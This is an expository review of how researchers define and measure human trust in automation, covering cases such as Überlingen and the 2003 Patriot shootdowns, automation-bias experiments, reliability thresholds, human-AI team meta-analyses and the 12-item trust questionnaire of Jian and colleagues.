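# Measuring Human Trust in Automation: Questionnaires, Behaviour, Scorecards and Models of Irrational Trust

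## What trust in automation means and how it differs from reliance

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine that does part of their work, such as an autopilot, an alarm or a program that recommends a decision. Psychologists and engineers study it because people often use such machines when they should not, or don't use them when they would help. To find out how far trust explains these errors, researchers have to measure it, but they disagree about how, partly because they define trust differently.

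A mid-air collision over the German town of Überlingen shows why the meaning of trust in automation matters. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at the same altitude. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and, when a collision is less than about 35 seconds away, directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives a timeline. A controller in Zurich instructed the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS issued a climb advisory, while the Boeing's issued a descend advisory. "It says 'climb'", the Tupolev's copilot objected. The commander answered, "He [the controller] is guiding us down". The Tupolev kept descending, the Boeing crew followed their own advisory, and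 the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, the BFU, lists 71 deaths.

The two crews may have trusted TCAS equally, even though they responded to it differently. The Tupolev's flight manual ranked controllers' instructions first and described TCAS as an additional instrument, whereas the Boeing operator's manual was clear that crews should follow the advisory. Investigators concluded that each crew did what its training prescribed.

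### Trust, reliance, compliance and trustworthiness

Most researchers take their definition of trust from Lee and See's (2004) review *Trust in automation*, which applied research on trust between people to machines. The review defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person faces uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. Both conditions matter, because someone who could check every output without effort, or who would lose nothing from an error, would not need trust.

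Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In this model, beliefs about a thing shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is behaviour, namely acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it. Workload, perceived risk and people's confidence in their own skill affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on.

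As Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a person may also distrust a system and still have to rely on it. In the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, largely because social barriers discouraged them from approaching the experts. That evidence comes from what students said in interviews and while thinking aloud, so it explains their reasons better than it shows how often they used each source.

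Confusing trust with reliance can distort research findings. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments on explainable AI, meaning systems that show users the grounds for their output. Both reported on "trust" but measured different things. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and defined trust as the share of cases in which they relied on the machine's prediction. Explanations raised that share. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions and measured trust with a survey scale. Explanations left the scores unchanged. The tasks also differed, so the definitions may not account for the whole discrepancy.

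Compliance is a narrower term that means acting when the system gives an alarm or prompt, as the Boeing crew did. It differs from staying passive while the system is silent or signals that all is well. Lee and See take this distinction from Meyer, who found in 2001 that people behaved more cautiously with systems that prompt them to act than with systems that signal normal operation. Someone can therefore respond to every alarm and still be wary when the system is silent.

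Trustworthiness, finally, belongs to the machine. It is how well the system in fact performs and behaves, whatever anyone thinks of it.

### What trust in a machine rests on

Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance covers what the automation does, especially its record of reliability. Process covers how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose covers why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

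For TCAS, performance is the record of past advisories. Process is how it calculates when two aircraft will come closest and coordinates opposite manoeuvres between them. Purpose was the weak point at Überlingen. The manufacturer's guide for pilots called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, although the designers intended it as a last line of defence that crews should follow even against a controller's instruction. A pilot could have been fully confident in its reliability and method and still have ranked it below the controller.

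Some experimental evidence suggests that people distinguish between the three grounds of trust. In a study using a simulated pasteurisation plant, Lee and Moray had participants rate their trust on each ground separately. Changes in the plant's performance mainly affected the performance ratings, while the presence of a fault affected the process ratings most. Lee and See add that trust with several grounds tends to be more robust than trust with one, which may explain why a single failure sometimes destroys trust and sometimes barely reduces it.

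### Where the measures came from

Researchers had been measuring trust between people long before they applied the idea to machines, and three of their approaches shaped what followed.

Julian Rotter published a questionnaire in 1967 that treats trust as a personality trait. Respondents rate general statements such as "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises." The scale's internal consistency, the degree to which its items agree with one another, is 0.76 out of a possible 1. When people took it again seven months later, their scores correlated with the first set at 0.56, so the trait is partly stable, but people's standing shifts noticeably over that time. Psychologists still measure trust this way. *Interpersonal Trust Short Scale (KUSIV3)* (Nießen, Beierlein and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-item scale that takes about 30 seconds.

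Trust in a particular person needs a different instrument. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", whether or not the first can monitor the second. It traces trust to three perceived qualities: ability, which is skill within some domain; benevolence, which is wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive; and integrity, which is keeping to principles that person accepts. These can vary independently. For example, a skilled and honest mentor with no attachment to an employee might pass on the employee's confession of mistakes if that helped the company. Because ability is specific to a domain, the question "Do you trust them?" needs to specify what they are trusted to do.

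Mayer and colleagues also separate willingness from action. A person takes a risk only by acting, which in their model happens when trust exceeds the perceived risk of the situation. They conclude that researchers need to measure trust with a survey and risk-taking by observing behaviour. Their definition differs slightly from Lee and See's, since willingness is closer to an intention than to an attitude. The difference matters in practice because, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026), many questionnaires on automation mix items about attitudes with items about intentions.

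Economists preferred to measure trust with real money. In the investment game of Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), which EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* summarises, two anonymous strangers each receive $10. The first can send any amount of it to the second, the experimenters triple that amount, and the second decides how much to return. If both players cared only about their own money, the second would return nothing, and the first, expecting this, would send nothing. But 30 of 32 first movers sent something, $5.16 on average. The amount sent became the standard behavioural measure of trust.

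The trust game probably does not measure trust alone. First movers lost about $0.50 on average, and Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, observe that people who saw the game purely as an investment would keep making bad investments. Some may send money out of kindness or to follow a norm. As in the cockpit, people in the laboratory can do the same thing for different reasons.

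### What carries over to machines

The three qualities that Mayer and colleagues name correspond closely to Lee and See's three grounds, as the table sets out.

| Between people | In automation | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | What does it do, and how reliably? |
| Integrity | Process | How does it work, and does the method suit the situation? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Why did its designers build it? |

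The last row fits automation worst because benevolence presupposes intentions. Lee and See hold that automation has no intentions, only a purpose its designers gave it. Scharowski and colleagues report that some philosophers go further and argue that we merely rely on objects, because trust involves accepting that another may betray us and an object cannot intentionally betray anyone. Mayer and colleagues similarly limit trust to parties whom people perceive as acting with volition. They write that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it.

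The objection holds only if trust must be an expectation of goodwill. Lee and See's definition requires only an expectation of help in reaching a goal, which a pilot can have of an instrument. People also attribute motives to machines, particularly machines that speak, which complicates the distinction between trust and reliance. The review *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), which covers work from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness, found that researchers still borrow Mayer's model, although it may not capture the social relationships people perceive with AI.

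Trust between people also differs from trust in automation in that each person knows the other is judging them. Lewandowsky and colleagues tested the effect of this in another simulated pasteurisation plant, where participants could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were delegating to a human operator, though the same automatic controller ran the pump in both conditions. Participants who thought others saw them as untrustworthy delegated more readily to the supposed human, but not to the machine. Participants' trust in their partner predicted delegation to the machine more strongly than delegation to the supposed human.

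Trust in automation may also develop in a different order from trust between people, which often starts from predictable behaviour and ends in faith. Muir and Moray found the reverse order in operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose before using it. Lee and See infer that the order depends on which information is available first, which would mean that a manual can shape a user's first answers on a questionnaire.

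Of the three approaches, the investment game transfers least well to automation, because an ordinary machine has no money to gain by keeping what it receives, and being generous to it makes little sense. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, and the paper's highlights state that people send less to a simulated counterpart. They may send less because they trust it less, or because there is no one to be kind to.

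### Over-trust, under-trust and calibration

Over-trust is trusting a system more than its trustworthiness warrants, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trusting it less. Trust calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness, and also the effort to bring them together. Over-reliance and under-reliance are errors in behaviour, in which a user follows a system's advice more or less often than would give the best results. Errors in trust and errors in reliance can occur separately. A user who trusts a system too much may follow good advice and come to no harm, and a user with well-judged doubts may follow bad advice because a deadline leaves no alternative.

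Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A user's trust has poor resolution if they trust an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. For example, a user might trust an autopilot in cruise but doubt it in a storm.

Calibration is harder to measure than to define, because measuring it requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) lacked such evidence and instead asked users whether their own trust matched the system's performance, a question to which an over-trusting user could sincerely answer yes. Even with good performance data, a trust rating of five out of seven has no obvious equivalent in percentage of correct outputs.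 It is therefore easier to show that trust rises and falls with reliability than to show that it is at the right level.

### Disposition, trust in one system, trust at one moment

Rotter measured people's general readiness to trust, which they bring to every encounter. This readiness matters most at the start, when a person knows little about the particular partner. It can be a misleading guide to how people behave with machines. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a scale for the general tendency to trust automation. In one condition, where the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers monitored it better than low scorers, detecting 53.4% of its failures against 18.7%.

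Users' trust in a system comes from their experience with it, their training and the system's reputation. This trust can be specific to that system. In simulated plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

Momentary trust is a person's attitude at the point of decision, such as the Tupolev crew's view of TCAS in the seconds after the climb advisory. It can differ from their settled view of the system when conditions change or an error has just occurred. Researchers can measure disposition to trust once, before anyone uses the system, but they can measure trust in a particular system only after some use, and momentary trust only by sampling repeatedly during the task.

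*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts existing measures of human trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological ones. Physiological measures, which include recordings of brain activity, are still less common than questionnaires. The main dispute is over which of three approaches to use. Researchers who regard trust as an attitude ask people about it, usually with a questionnaire completed after using the system. Others think actions are better evidence than answers, so they observe whether people accept, check or override the machine's output. A third group rates the machine itself on a scorecard, a fixed list of items that summarises the evidence about a system so that people can judge how far to trust it.

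## What too much and too little trust do to human-machine teams

A human-machine team is one or more people and an automated system working on a shared task. Researchers judge it by the joint result, so a team can do badly even when the machine or the person is excellent alone. Too much trust worsens the result when people stop catching the machine's errors, and too little worsens it when they discard or repeat work the machine does well.

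### How over-trust causes harm

The harm from too much trust usually starts with less checking. Checking takes attention, and someone who has watched a system succeed many times may see little reason to continue. Psychologists call the result complacency, meaning that operators detect fewer malfunctions when a machine does a task than when they do it by hand. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives an example from Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that drivers must supervise. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote after a test drive that he had become so comfortable that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The US road safety regulator later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot by drivers played an apparent role.

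Less checking leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a pilot may let an aircraft drift from its planned altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter shows the drift. An error of commission is following a wrong prompt. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots in a simulator to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

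Loss of skill takes longer to appear. People who leave a task to a machine practise it less, and newcomers may never learn it properly. This makes them worse at spotting the machine's errors and at taking over when it fails. Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence of this from aviation and medicine but do not measure the loss themselves.

People can also over-rely on automation without over-trusting it. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour reliably, but still preferred to use them because doing so reduced the professional risk of their decisions.

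### Weak and strong automation bias

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, instead of checking other available evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak when people never look at evidence that contradicts the cue, and strong when they have seen that evidence and still follow the cue. Weak bias is a failure of attention, whereas strong bias involves judging the machine more reliable than the contradicting evidence.

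An experiment in which Lyell and colleagues gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated electronic prescribing system illustrates weak bias. In simpler cases, wrong advice from the software raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with having no advice. The researchers attributed this partly to students looking at less of the information that could have exposed the error.

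Strong bias is harder to demonstrate. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38 (7% of the assisted estimates). Time pressure made these mistakes more severe but not more common.

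One objection is that an unsure expert may be right to defer to a system with a good record, even if a particular decision turns out badly. Rosbach's team did not control for the experts' confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who knows that a scoring system's data include few gig workers. If he defers to it about an applicant with irregular but legitimate income, he is biased however unsure he feels. The reply is convincing for the loan officer, who has a specific reason to doubt that output, but less so for the pathologists, since nothing shows that they had such a reason.

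Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence. Their participants used another player's record to judge whether that player would cooperate, then received advice and chose whether to cooperate themselves. Among participants who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% of those encouraged to cooperate by advice labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

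Neither kind of bias applies to people who had no practical way to check the system's output. Some scholars see automation bias in the Israeli military's use of Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets in Gaza, because analysts reportedly approved some targets within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues disagree, arguing that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the fault lies in how the military used the system.

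### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks and shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. Researchers often cite these deaths as a classic example of over-trust in automation.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings. A symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight towards them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself as friendly and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado. In a separate incident,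 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

The board found several causes for the loss of the Tornado:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq might use, and a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that gave its crew no warning.
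- The battery lacked the codes for another identification signal that coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The Army trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", with little practice in recognising false alarms.

The board added that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

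The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined how the Army operated Patriot throughout the war. Its task force found that the system ran largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. A low error rate was therefore not enough. If the software mistook only one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would produce about as many false missiles as real ones.

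Sources disagree on how far over-trust explains the deaths. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, write that in both cases the operators had the time and ability to see that the tracks were not missiles, but failed to because the Army had trained them not to question the system. This fits poorly with the board's account of the Tornado, in which the Patriot crew had a minute, no reply to their identification signal and little outside information. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on a 2004 paper, state that operators followed the system even after noticing that some displays were wrong. That would be strong automation bias, but the board doesn't mention the crew that shot down the Tornado noticing any such errors. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*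 (2004).

Over-trust describes the Army as an organisation better than it describes this crew. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), exercises before the war had already shown that Patriot positively identified too few aircraft. Army guidance still made automatic engagement the default. Requiring human approval did not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft.

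Doubting the system would also have been risky, because a crew that paused over every track might have spared the Tornado but let a missile through. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the other as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

### The school strike at Minab

The cause of a more recent case is still contested. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir's Maven, a targeting system that uses AI, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings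 by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether analysts did not look at contrary evidence, dismissed it or had no time to consider it. If the intelligence was out of date, analysts could have approved the strike even if their trust in the software matched its usual performance.

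### How under-trust causes harm

Under-trust causes harm when people ignore correct warnings, redo work the machine has done well or switch off a useful aid. These losses attract less attention than a shootdown because they are often errors the machine would have prevented.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* measures such a loss. Participants decided whether a signal was present, sometimes with an aid that gave its own judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid's sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well a detector separates signals from noise, was 3. A detector with a d′ of 3 and no bias towards either answer is right about 93% of the time. The study compared the human-aid teams with mathematical models of how people might combine their own judgement with the aid's. The teams performed almost as poorly as the least efficient models, and participants used the aid's information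 less efficiently than people working in pairs used each other's.

People may also abandon a system after seeing it fail, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) called this algorithm aversion. After a single visible error, a team may lose the benefit of the system's later correct answers.

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Its Aegis air-defence system, which can operate much as Patriot does, had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army, which favoured Patriot's automatic decisions, with the Navy, which taught crews that parts of Aegis were prone to fail and preferred human decisions. The case is weak evidence of distrust, however, because the ship was fighting Iranian vessels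 at the time and the crew, under stress, seem to have missed the correct information rather than disbelieved it.

### Why false alarms and misses have different effects

People's distrust depends on the kind of errors a system makes as well as the number. A warning system can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is wrong (a miss). In theory, false alarms should make people slower to comply with alarms, and misses should make them less willing to do nothing while the system is silent.

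Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect spoken alert. The other two had alerts that were right in only 60% of trials, one because of false alarms and the other because of misses. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

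| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms (out of 40 failures) | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms (out of 40 normal trials) | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Students' sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to respond to a failure (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Time to respond when the alarm was correct (seconds) | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

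As predicted, an alarm that missed events made students check the gauge when it was silent and track the target worse. They still responded quickly when it sounded, because it gave no false alarms.

False alarms did more damage. Students still accepted 93% of the correct alarms but took about four times as long as those with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Despite the checking, they also accepted 35% of the false alarms. Their tracking suffered even while the aid was silent. This aid never missed a failure, so students could have safely ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Their distrust of its alarms, which were often wrong, had spread to its silence.

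Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, because the operator can see the error at once, while a miss may pass unseen. They also acknowledge that the sounds may have been distracting. The aid prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and the aid prone to misses sounded in 8. The experiment had only about eight students in each group, and its aids were wrong 40% of the time, so it shows that distrust can spread in this way but not how often it does at work.

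People do not always respond to false alarms this way. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, gave each of 60 students one of four aids that were equally good at telling signals from noise but differed in how readily they raised an alarm. The students responded to about 97% of alarms whichever aid they had. Zuniga and colleagues attribute this to how easy it was to check an alarm, which took little more than switching windows. Their aids also raised false alarms in at most 15% of cases where nothing was happening, compared with 80% in Dixon's experiment.

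### How reliable an aid needs to be

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable an imperfect aid has to be before it is better than none. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether the aid significantly helped or harmed performance, and fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Reliability here means the share of all cases in which the aid is right, whether it sounds an alarm or stays silent.

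Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US aviation regulator. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured how large each effect was, not just whether it was statistically significant. Their line was

*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

where *d* is the difference between performance with and without the aid, in standard deviations. It reaches zero at a reliability of about 65%, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in results. Furthermore, the harmful effects all came from two studies by one research group using very similar tasks. Without them, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a threshold at all.

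The 70% figure is therefore a rough guide, and it applies to people who could see the underlying data and knew that the aid made mistakes. A reliability figure also doesn't show which kind of error an aid tends to make. Both faulty aids in Dixon's experiment were 60% reliable, but the one prone to false alarms did more harm.

The reliability figure also depends heavily on how many correct silences one counts, meaning cases where the system rightly gives no warning. Rein and colleagues assessed software that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft may come too close to each other. Its reliability was above 72% when they counted a large number of correct silences and below 39% when they counted none. Counting many correct silences can be misleading, because a Patriot system that misidentified 40 of the 41,000 coalition flights would still be over 99.9% reliable.

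### Whether teams outperform people or machines alone

The experiments so far show particular ways in which trust goes wrong. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked at the overall result by pooling 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations.

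Human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures the researchers used, leaving the task to the stronger party would have been better on average, but law or safety may require a human decision.

Teams did better than either the person or the AI alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the team's success depended on that person knowing when to override the AI.

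Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues show the difference. In the first, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 69%, so for every 100 reviews, people changed four more AI answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the second, classifying images of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 90%, so people corrected 17 more AI answers per 100 images than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The pooled averages cannot confirm this, because they do not measure how often people followed good or bad advice.

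Results also depended on the type of task. Teams had performance losses when choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and apparent gains when creating something such as text or images (*g* = 0.19), although the gains were not statistically significant. The result for creating content is relevant to professionals who use language models to draft documents or write code, but the experiments end in June 2023, so they are weak evidence about today's models.

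*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiments Vaccaro's team analysed gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were correct. Teams tended to beat the better of the human and the AI working alone in those conditions (*g* = 0.12) and to fall short in the others (*g* = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. No experiment varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

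*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025 and found that most reported benefits for human-AI teams. However, the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. If "benefit" often meant doing better than a clinician alone, the finding is compatible with Vaccaro's, where teams also outperformed unaided people.

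## Measuring trust by asking people

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly, and the person who holds it can usually report it better than anyone else. Most researchers therefore use questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them, and argues that a study which records only behaviour does not measure trust. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) makes the same argument about tests of defence systems, because people may hand a task to a machine out of boredom, whether or not they trust it.

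Researchers still have to choose the right questions. People may misread a question, answer carelessly or report a feeling other than trust. Psychologists therefore build scales, which are sets of statements, called items, that people rate. They combine the ratings into a score, then test whether scores rise and fall when trust should.

### How researchers build a scale

The first step is to collect items. For *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), researchers gathered 63 items from six existing measures of trust in people, robots and software. They also interviewed 12 people and held two focus groups to find anything these measures had missed, and removed redundant items.

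Next, a large group of people rate the items, usually from 1 to 7, with a particular system in mind. Some items describe distrust, to offset the tendency to agree with everything.

Factor analysis then shows which items belong together. If people who rate a system as dependable also tend to rate it as reliable, both ratings probably reflect one underlying attitude, which psychologists call a factor. An exploratory analysis estimates how many factors the ratings contain. A confirmatory analysis measures how well a proposed structure fits the ratings. Two common measures of fit are RMSEA, which should be below 0.06, and CFI, which should be at least 0.95.

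Researchers also check that the items agree with one another. The usual reliability coefficient is Cronbach's alpha, which concerns the consistency of the questionnaire, not of the machine. For *k* items with similar spread and an average correlation of *r*, it is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A long scale can look consistent even if its items agree only moderately. If the average correlation between items is 0.5, three items give an alpha of 0.75 and 12 items give 0.92. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) recommend an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one. They also recommend keeping it below 0.95, because a higher value suggests that the items repeat one another.

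The last step is to test the scores against something outside the questionnaire. People should score a good system higher than a bad one, and their scores should help predict what they do. Alpha cannot replace this test, because twelve items about whether a robot looks friendly could have an excellent alpha without measuring trust.

### The 12-item scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues described how they built the most widely used scale in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and the journal version followed in 2000. Razin and Feigh found that 21.7% of the 173 experiments they reviewed used the scale.

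Jian and colleagues wanted to derive the items from evidence about how people use words, not from a theory of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which words had to do with trust. Another 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 people rated how similar the 30 most closely related words were, two at a time, and ten of these people did so with machines in mind. The researchers used the ratings to sort the words into 12 groups and wrote a statement for each group. For example, "The system is reliable" represents a group that includes honesty, reliability, friendship and love.

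The table shows all 12 items with the answers of an invented office worker, Ana. She uses a chatbot to draft letters, which it does well, and to find references, which it sometimes makes up.

| Item (1 = not at all, 7 = extremely) | Ana's rating | Reversed rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system is deceptive | 4 | 4 |
| 2. The system behaves in an underhanded manner | 4 | 4 |
| 3. I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs | 6 | 2 |
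| 4. I am wary of the system | 6 | 2 |
| 5. The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | 5 | 3 |
| 6. I am confident in the system | 4 | – |
| 7. The system provides security | 4 | – |
| 8. The system has integrity | 4 | – |
| 9. The system is dependable | 6 | – |
| 10. The system is reliable | 6 | – |
| 11. I can trust the system | 5 | – |
| 12. I am familiar with the system | 6 | – |

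The original method produces one score. Researchers subtract each of the first five ratings from 8, so that a high number always means trust, then average all 12 ratings. Ana's reversed ratings add up to 15 and her other ratings to 35, so her score is 50 ÷ 12, or 4.2. Her trust appears lukewarm, just above the midpoint of 4.

Scoring the trust and distrust items separately distinguishes Ana from a newcomer with the same overall score of 4.2. Ana averages 5.0 for trust and 5.0 for distrust, because she has good reasons for both. The newcomer might average 3.0 for trust and 2.2 for distrust, because he has no basis yet for either. Scharowski and colleagues use a similar example and suggest that a pattern like Ana's is best when a system does some tasks well and others badly.

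George Mason University's database of scales rates the 12-item scale at 46%, because its development met 6 of 13 checks. The original paper did not define trust, test the scale's reliability or validity, or use enough participants for the number of initial items. The database's reviewers also note that participants rated single words and it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements.

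The reviewers also note that the word groups behind the items seem to match those for trust between people. In the 1998 report, the groups do match the diagram labelled that way, but the accompanying text describes them as the groups for machines. The labels on two diagrams may have been swapped.

The 46% reflects how the developers built and reported the scale, not how well it has worked since. Jian and colleagues called it a proposed scale and recommended testing whether people's ratings and use of a system both fell as its performance got worse.

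### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian and colleagues combined trust and distrust items because the more closely people linked a word to trust, the less they linked it to distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. However, this was a correlation across words. It shows that "honesty" and "betrayal" have opposite meanings, not that a person who trusts a particular system has no distrust of it.

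Later studies asked people to rate actual or simulated systems. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, combined data from six US Army Research Laboratory experiments in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment. The 91 participants completed the scale repeatedly, giving 503 usable responses. An exploratory analysis found two factors, one for the five distrust items and one for the other seven, which together explained 72% of the variation. To check whether people who answered most often were distorting the result, the researchers repeated the analysis with only each person's first response and found the same two factors.

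The two factors had a correlation of 0.56 after the researchers reversed the distrust ratings. The item about familiarity fitted worst, which makes sense because people can be familiar with a system they do not trust. Wright and colleagues describe the fit of the two-factor model as good, but their chi-square test was statistically significant in both datasets, which normally means that a model leaves some of the pattern in the data unexplained.

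They then rescored one of the experiments, in which 20 people worked with the agent under four conditions. Participants who thought the agent made more errors gave lower trust ratings in every condition, but their distrust ratings were significantly higher in only one. But separate scores did not make every result clearer. The combined score was significantly lower when participants had to teach the agent than when it showed them what it had learned from them. With separate scores, the drop in trust was only marginally significant and distrust did not change significantly.

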